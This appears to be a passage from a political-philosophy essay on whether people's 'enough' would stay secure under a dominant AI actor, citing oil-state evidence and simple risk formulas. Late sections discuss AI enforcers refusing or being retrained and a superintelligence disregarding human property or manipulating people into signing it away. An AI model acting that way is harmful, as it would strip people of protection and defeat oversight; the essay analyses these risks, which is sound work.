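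A defender could say that people have enough political standing if they govern their own towns. This is probably the best version of the defence, and it is much more demanding than a promise of money. It works only if the remaining questions are minor. Some of them would be about what the most capable AI may do: whether it designs children, whether anyone may own a copy of a human mind, and how much of space people may settle. People who have all the money they need will still disagree about these things, and a town council can't decide them for the world.

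## Would everyone's share be secure if one actor controlled it?

Suppose Frankfurt is right, the threshold is purely material, and a dominant AI actor pays everyone enough to live well. Nobody then has a claim to anything more. Someone who accepts all of this should still ask whether the payments will continue, because people who lost them would fall below the threshold. She can judge the actor's dominance by a standard she already accepts, which is how likely everyone is to keep having enough.

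### Why enough has to last

In *Disadvantage* (2007), the political philosophers Wolff and de-Shalit treat risk and insecurity as a central part of being badly off. They start from functionings, Sen's term for what a person manages to do or be, such as being well fed or having a home. In a later response to Nussbaum, they explain that people need to be able to sustain a functioning over time and not have to worry about losing it.

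Suppose Rosa and Karl each receive $100,000 a year. Rosa's money comes from a pension fund that the courts would force to pay. Karl's comes from an AI company that can stop paying at any time. Rosa and Karl rank equally on the head count and the summed shortfall this year, but Karl knows he is more likely than Rosa to be poor in ten years.

Frankfurt could reply that Karl lacks security, not money. Whether that's true depends on what more money would do for him. If a larger income would let him save enough to live on, he can reasonably blame his worry on having too little, so by Frankfurt's own test he doesn't have enough. If the company could seize his savings too, no amount of money would make him secure or relieve his worry, but the years he might spend in poverty would still have to count under the doctrine.

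Wolff and de-Shalit also describe "corrosive disadvantage", which is likely to spread from one part of life to others. Karl's insecurity could be corrosive. If the company can cut off individuals, he has a reason not to criticise it, and he may stay silent all his life even if it never cuts anyone off.

How long a share is likely to last depends heavily on small differences in risk. If h is the chance each year that the actor withdraws the share for good, the chance that people still have it after T years is

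(1 − h)ᵀ

| Chance of withdrawal each year | Still in place after 30 years | After 100 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 97% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.7% | 99% | 90% |

These percentages are illustrations, since nobody knows what h would be. An annual risk of 1% would probably end the arrangement within a century. If AI let people live for a thousand years, most of them would lose their share before they died, even at an annual risk of 0.1%.

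The formula applies only if the yearly risk stays constant. If the risk instead starts at 1% and halves every decade, as the payments become customary and harder to stop, the share has about an 82% chance of lasting indefinitely. So whether the share lasts depends less on how generous the actor is at the start than on whether anything makes withdrawal less likely over time.

### Losing the reason to invest in people

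*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) makes the best-known argument that people would become more likely to lose their share. Drago and Laine think states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and can affect whether those in charge keep their positions. A government funded by income tax collects more when its citizens earn more, so it has a reason to pay for schools, roads and reliable courts. Technology companies offered programmers free meals and laundry when programmers were scarce.

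If machines did every job more cheaply than people, the first reason would disappear. Companies would stop hiring, and governments would collect revenue from AI firms instead of from wages. Parents might still want human teachers, but a government would no longer gain a more productive workforce by paying teachers. People without wages would also lose their influence as customers and as workers who could strike. The second reason would weaken too if machines could spot and put down a revolt.

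Drago and Laine add that competition would make things worse, because a country that taxed its AI companies to pay a basic income might fall behind one that didn't. This concern applies more to rival powers than to a single dominant actor, which would have no competitors. That actor could be generous for as long as it liked, but it would have no practical need to be.

An earlier essay, which its author later reworked for the series, expressed less concern about poverty. It accepted that governments could pay a basic income and that even a small rate of charitable giving could provide a lot. If American billionaires gave 1% of their wealth to people abroad, their total wealth would have to grow roughly 70,000-fold for that 1% to provide the equivalent of $500,000 for everyone on Earth. This wouldn't take long in an economy that doubled every few months. The essay's main concern was a society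 in which nobody without capital could rise. A strict sufficientarian need not object to that, as long as everybody has enough. But the essay also argued that any kindness would then depend on the goodwill of whoever was in charge. That dependence makes it less certain that people will continue to have enough.

Predictions like these have failed before. LawAI's *Liberalism Forever* (2026) compares today's pessimists to Karl Marx, who expected industrial capitalism to push down wages and concentrate power until it collapsed. Wages are now far higher than in his day, inequality is lower and more people share political power. LawAI credits these changes to the liberal institutions of the early industrial countries, including property rights, freedom of contract and democratic government.

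The comparison offers limited reassurance because employers needed workers and armies needed soldiers throughout that period. Liberal institutions may have tamed industrial capitalism only because the people they protected were also useful. History doesn't show whether they would have succeeded otherwise, since no country has yet tried to sustain a democracy without needing its citizens' work. LawAI is also defending institutions that divide power, so its argument doesn't support trusting an actor that could ignore them.

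### What oil states have done

Some governments already get much of their money from oil or minerals instead of taxes on what people earn, so they depend less on their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states. Many have grown slowly and stayed poor, a pattern known as the resource curse.

Norway is the main exception among resource-rich states. Its government gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, and its sovereign wealth fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 for each Norwegian. *Benefiting the Resource Rich* (Havro and Santiso, 2011) counts Chile as a second success. So everyone can have enough even when one state controls an enormous resource.

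Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had an honest civil service before it found oil. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote, doubts that other countries can easily copy Norway. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic avoided this. Norwegians could also vote out a government that kept the money, whereas people living on payments from an actor that nobody can remove would have no such recourse.

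In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine contrast Norway with the Democratic Republic of Congo, where nearly three-quarters of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024 despite an estimated $24 trillion of untapped minerals. A reader objected that the two countries differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show that good institutions made the difference. The objection is fair, since Congo has also been through terrible wars, and minerals still in the ground bring in no income.

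Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a much better comparison. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, both then spent decades under one autocrat, and both took in slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's small circle kept the oil money, they fell from 263 to 109, which was still worse than the average for sub-Saharan Africa.

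Eibl and Hertog (2024), in *From Rents to Welfare*, attribute such differences to the dangers rulers face. They studied the Oman of the 1960s and 1970s, then used statistical comparisons across oil-rich and oil-poor states to estimate how different kinds of subversion affected welfare over the long term. They conclude that rulers of oil states buy off the population when a movement threatens to overthrow the whole system. Where there is no such threat, they expect narrow cliques to enrich themselves and provide little welfare.

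If this is right, Oman's example should give little reassurance to people living under a dominant AI actor, because that actor would have no revolt to fear and nobody to buy off. Drago and Laine add that a regime that gives in to a threat can go back to repression once the threat has passed.

The comparison has limits. Oil reserves run low and prices fall, which is partly why several Gulf states have recently cut subsidies and introduced new taxes. An AI economy might never need such measures. Rulers also want different things, and the behaviour of a few autocrats with oil tells us little about what the people who run AI companies would do. We can conclude from the evidence that a ruler with ample income and no need of the population may provide for people very well or very badly, but we can't tell how likely either outcome is.

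### Whether cheap generosity is likely

Optimists can reply that if keeping everyone comfortable takes 1% of wealth or less, as Scott Alexander's figures suggest, even a mildly kind owner would do it. Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, expects people to give this much because many of those getting rich from AI have said they are interested in giving money away afterwards.

The actor gives if it cares more about other people's welfare than about what it gives up. As the amount it gives up approaches zero, so does the amount of concern required. This argument holds up well for an actor with some goodwill, but not for an actor with none, or for one that gains something by keeping people in need, such as their obedience.

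Equatorial Guinea shows that people can go without basic health care even when it would cost little to provide. Spending an extra $100 per person on it each year would have cost just over 1% of the country's resource income, about the share Alexander has in mind. The country had the money for decades, but its child death rate remained among the highest in the world.

Even if paying everyone a share costs the actor almost nothing, it would also lose almost nothing by stopping, unless someone could penalise it. Even an unkind baker has a reason to keep selling bread, because stopping would end the baker's income. But people who depend on a gift have to rely on the giver's character, and on the character of whoever takes over.

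Land is an exception, because growth doesn't make more of it. Eight billion people live on a planet that the actor might want for something else, so leaving them where they are could become one of the bigger sacrifices it makes for them.

A tiny share might not keep the peace either. Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, found that transferring a large part of an oil windfall can prevent conflict, while transferring a small part can start it. Direct payments to people prevented conflict most effectively. This hardly matters to a dominant actor, which would win any fight, but among several powers an uprising in one could draw in the others. Those powers might have to share far more than 1% to keep everyone safe.

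### One actor or several

Whether a single actor is safer than several depends on how the danger on each side is spread over time. A sole controller might turn out to be bad, and people would mostly find this out early. Rivals might fight a ruinous war in any year. If q is the chance that the sole controller proves bad and r is the yearly chance of such a war, the two arrangements are equally safe over T years when

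1 − q = (1 − r)ᵀ

If q is 20% and the period is a century, the break-even value of r is about a 0.22% chance of war each year, or one in 450. People are more likely to keep enough under rivals if the chance of war is lower than that, and under the single actor if it is higher.

| Chance that the sole controller proves bad | Break-even yearly risk of war, over 100 years | Over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
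| 5% | 0.05% | 0.005% |
| 20% | 0.22% | 0.022% |
| 50% | 0.69% | 0.069% |

These figures are illustrations too. They show how much the answer changes with guesses about q and r, which the doctrine can't settle.

The longer period favours the single actor, because the risk of a bad controller arises once while the risk of war recurs. But a sole controller's risk would probably recur as well. Leaders die or are replaced, and a decent founder may have a cruel successor. If a controller that starts out well then has a 0.1% chance each year of turning bad, the break-even annual risk of war over a century rises from 0.22% to about 0.32%. The risks of the struggle for dominance also count against the single actor. Rivals who expect the winner to take everything have a reason to cut corners on safety or attack first.

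People online disagree sharply about what q should be. One side thinks that advanced AI will follow its developer's published rules, much as a good remote worker follows company policy. They argue that a chief executive who wanted to redirect it to his own ends would need a skilled team to keep the secret for months, and that several of OpenAI's safety researchers have already quit and founded competitors. The other side replies that Stalin took over the Soviet Union largely by putting loyal people in key posts, and that a whole company could act against everyone outside it without any internal conspiracy.

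Several powers could also protect people in a way the formula leaves out. Suppose there are five, each providing for a fifth of humanity and each with an independent 20% chance of proving bad. The chance that all five are good is only 33%, compared with 80% for a single actor with the same 20% chance of proving bad. On average, though, 80% of people would keep enough in either case. And if any one of the five had enough to provide for everybody, people would go without only if all five proved bad, and the chance of that is about 0.03%.

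The optimists' point about low cost therefore supports having several providers, since each could easily replace the others. But the 0.03% figure is much too hopeful. A cruel power might block outside help, and if one power neglects people because it no longer needs workers, the others may well do the same.

Sharing power by agreement is an alternative to both a single ruler and armed rivals. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) points out that a guaranteed 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of all of it, and uses this to explain why the United States should promise to share power and benefits with others. The argument is even stronger for a sufficientarian. If giving everyone enough takes 1% of the pie, a country with 80% and a country with 20% can both provide enough for all their people, while the gamble leaves one of them with nothing.

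Forethought also warns that even a democratic country could turn autocratic once it no longer needs human labour for its economy or army. If one project has to lead, Forethought wants power within it divided among companies in one country, among a group of democracies, or across the whole world. Each option would keep some of the benefit of avoiding war without leaving everyone's share to one party's judgment.

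Research on inequality today offers some indirect evidence. Schmidt and Juijn (2021) concluded in *Economic inequality and the long-term future* that reducing income inequality in rich countries would probably benefit people over a few decades, over centuries, and over the whole future of humanity. For the longest period, they argued that inequality raises existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or permanent damage to humanity's prospects.

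They argue that large gaps in income can lower trust and help a rich minority capture the government, which then spends less on public goods such as preparing for disasters. They also consider whether an enlightened elite might plan for the distant future better than voters do, and note that rich donors already pay for much of the work on existential risk. But they doubt that elite influence would be steady enough, and warn that a society that had lost the power to check its elite might be unable to reverse a bad decision.

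A strict sufficientarian can accept this argument, because it objects to inequality only for what it causes. It is less clear how far the argument applies to a dominant AI actor. Schmidt and Juijn studied modest changes in countries like those of the OECD, and call the long-term part of their case speculative. Some of their evidence also doesn't fit the AI case. An OECD study they cite found that inequality slowed growth when the poorest 40% of households fell behind, but not when the very rich pulled further ahead. Under universal abundance, the gap would be at the top.

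The point about capture applies much better to a single dominant actor, which wouldn't even have to lobby. But Schmidt and Juijn also name conflict between states as a key driver of existential risk, because arms races make both deliberate attacks and accidents more likely. That counts in favour of a single actor, so each side can draw on their work in making its estimate.

### Shares that are hard to lose

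People might be able to lower these risks by deciding in advance who owns what. The July 2026 reply to *AI 2040* proposed making everyone's share of space resources inalienable, so that no one could sell their share, borrow against it, or lease it for a thousand years. American law already treats Social Security benefits in much the same way. The reply cites Russia in the 1990s as a warning. The government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, but most people sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few owners controlled the companies.

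A ban on sales protects people from bad bargains and from pressure to sell. It also prevents trades they would welcome, such as swapping a distant star for something useful now. More seriously, it doesn't stop anyone from taking people's shares by force or changing the law. One reader answered that the rich would use their property to get favourable laws passed, so once inequality passed some point, it would keep growing.

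The same reply suggested allocating space in stages. People would divide everything within 1,000 light years now, and leave each further shell of 1,000 light years to a later competition or civic process. They could then correct one round's mistakes in the next, and those who lost out early would still have something to hope for. Another reader pointed out that people could claim extra shares by copying themselves. The reply's author would count all copies as one person.

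Staged allocation works only if someone can run the later rounds fairly. A dominant actor could simply take the shells that had not yet been allocated. Power must therefore already be dispersed for the plan to work, though the plan may then help keep it dispersed.

Forethought similarly recommends that laws and institutions expire unless people renew them. Its model is Intelsat, the international satellite network, which began under interim agreements. Talks on permanent agreements started five years later, and those came into force four years after that. But an income guarantee that lapsed after 20 years would make people less secure, because they would worry about whether it would be renewed. It would make more sense for the controller's powers to expire while everyone's share continued.

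Outsiders can enforce a promise only if they have something to withhold. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan are essential to the chip industry, and Forethought thinks this would give them real bargaining power early in a period of rapid AI progress. They might lose that power once the leader in AI could make everything itself. A commenter on *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* says people should ask for a constitutional guarantee now, while those in power still need them. The commenter also hopes that AI which reliably obeys the law would enforce the guarantee better than a president or dictator would.

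The strongest protection would be for the AI systems that made the actor powerful to refuse any order to cut people off. But if they would refuse, the actor doesn't fully control them and isn't dominant in this respect. If the actor can retrain them, everyone's share still depends on the actor's intentions.

Designing the enforcers is also difficult. Forethought observes that enforcers built to different designs wouldn't all share the same bug, but that each new design adds another chance that one of them is faulty. If each design has a 1% chance of a serious flaw, using one design everywhere carries a 1% chance that every enforcer fails. With ten designs, it is almost impossible for all of them to fail, but there is nearly a 10% chance that at least one does.

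### If property means nothing

All the safeguards based on ownership assume that property rights will still be respected. The essay that called galactic shareholding a failure of imagination argues that they won't be. It says property has always rested on force. The Spanish took the Aztecs' gold because they had better weapons. A superintelligent AI, or an executive it obeyed, would have no more reason to respect a share certificate than people have to respect the marks dogs leave on trees. Even an AI that did respect contracts could persuade people to sign everything away. *Dos Capital* quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who similarly compares a legal claim on a superintelligence to a crayon note held up in front of the sea.

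The essay also says that if there were many AIs, they might respect one another's property to avoid fighting, but that there is no reason to expect them to include humans. A reader replied that in evolutionary game theory, animals that leave a place to whoever got there first can do better than animals that always fight or always give way. AIs that broke this rule with humans might weaken it among themselves.

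This reply gives people limited hope. Respecting the first arrival makes sense when a fight would harm both sides, but a fight with humans might not harm an AI. People today sometimes win lawsuits against far stronger companies, but they win because a state enforces the judgment. AIs that wanted to keep the rule could apply it only to parties able to fight back.

A kind AI might ignore existing property too. According to the essay, an AI that truly cared about humanity would have no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it arrived. Astral Codex Ten likewise allows that AI could change things so much that property relations become meaningless. People could then have enough without owning anything, but their security would not come from their savings or shares.

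Property is far from certain to disappear, and those who built the AI systems would have reasons to keep the order that made them rich. But the more likely it is to disappear, the less anyone should rely on a share that exists only on paper. Karl's savings, a galaxy that nobody may sell and a constitutional right to an income would be safe only if someone with power of their own was willing to defend them.
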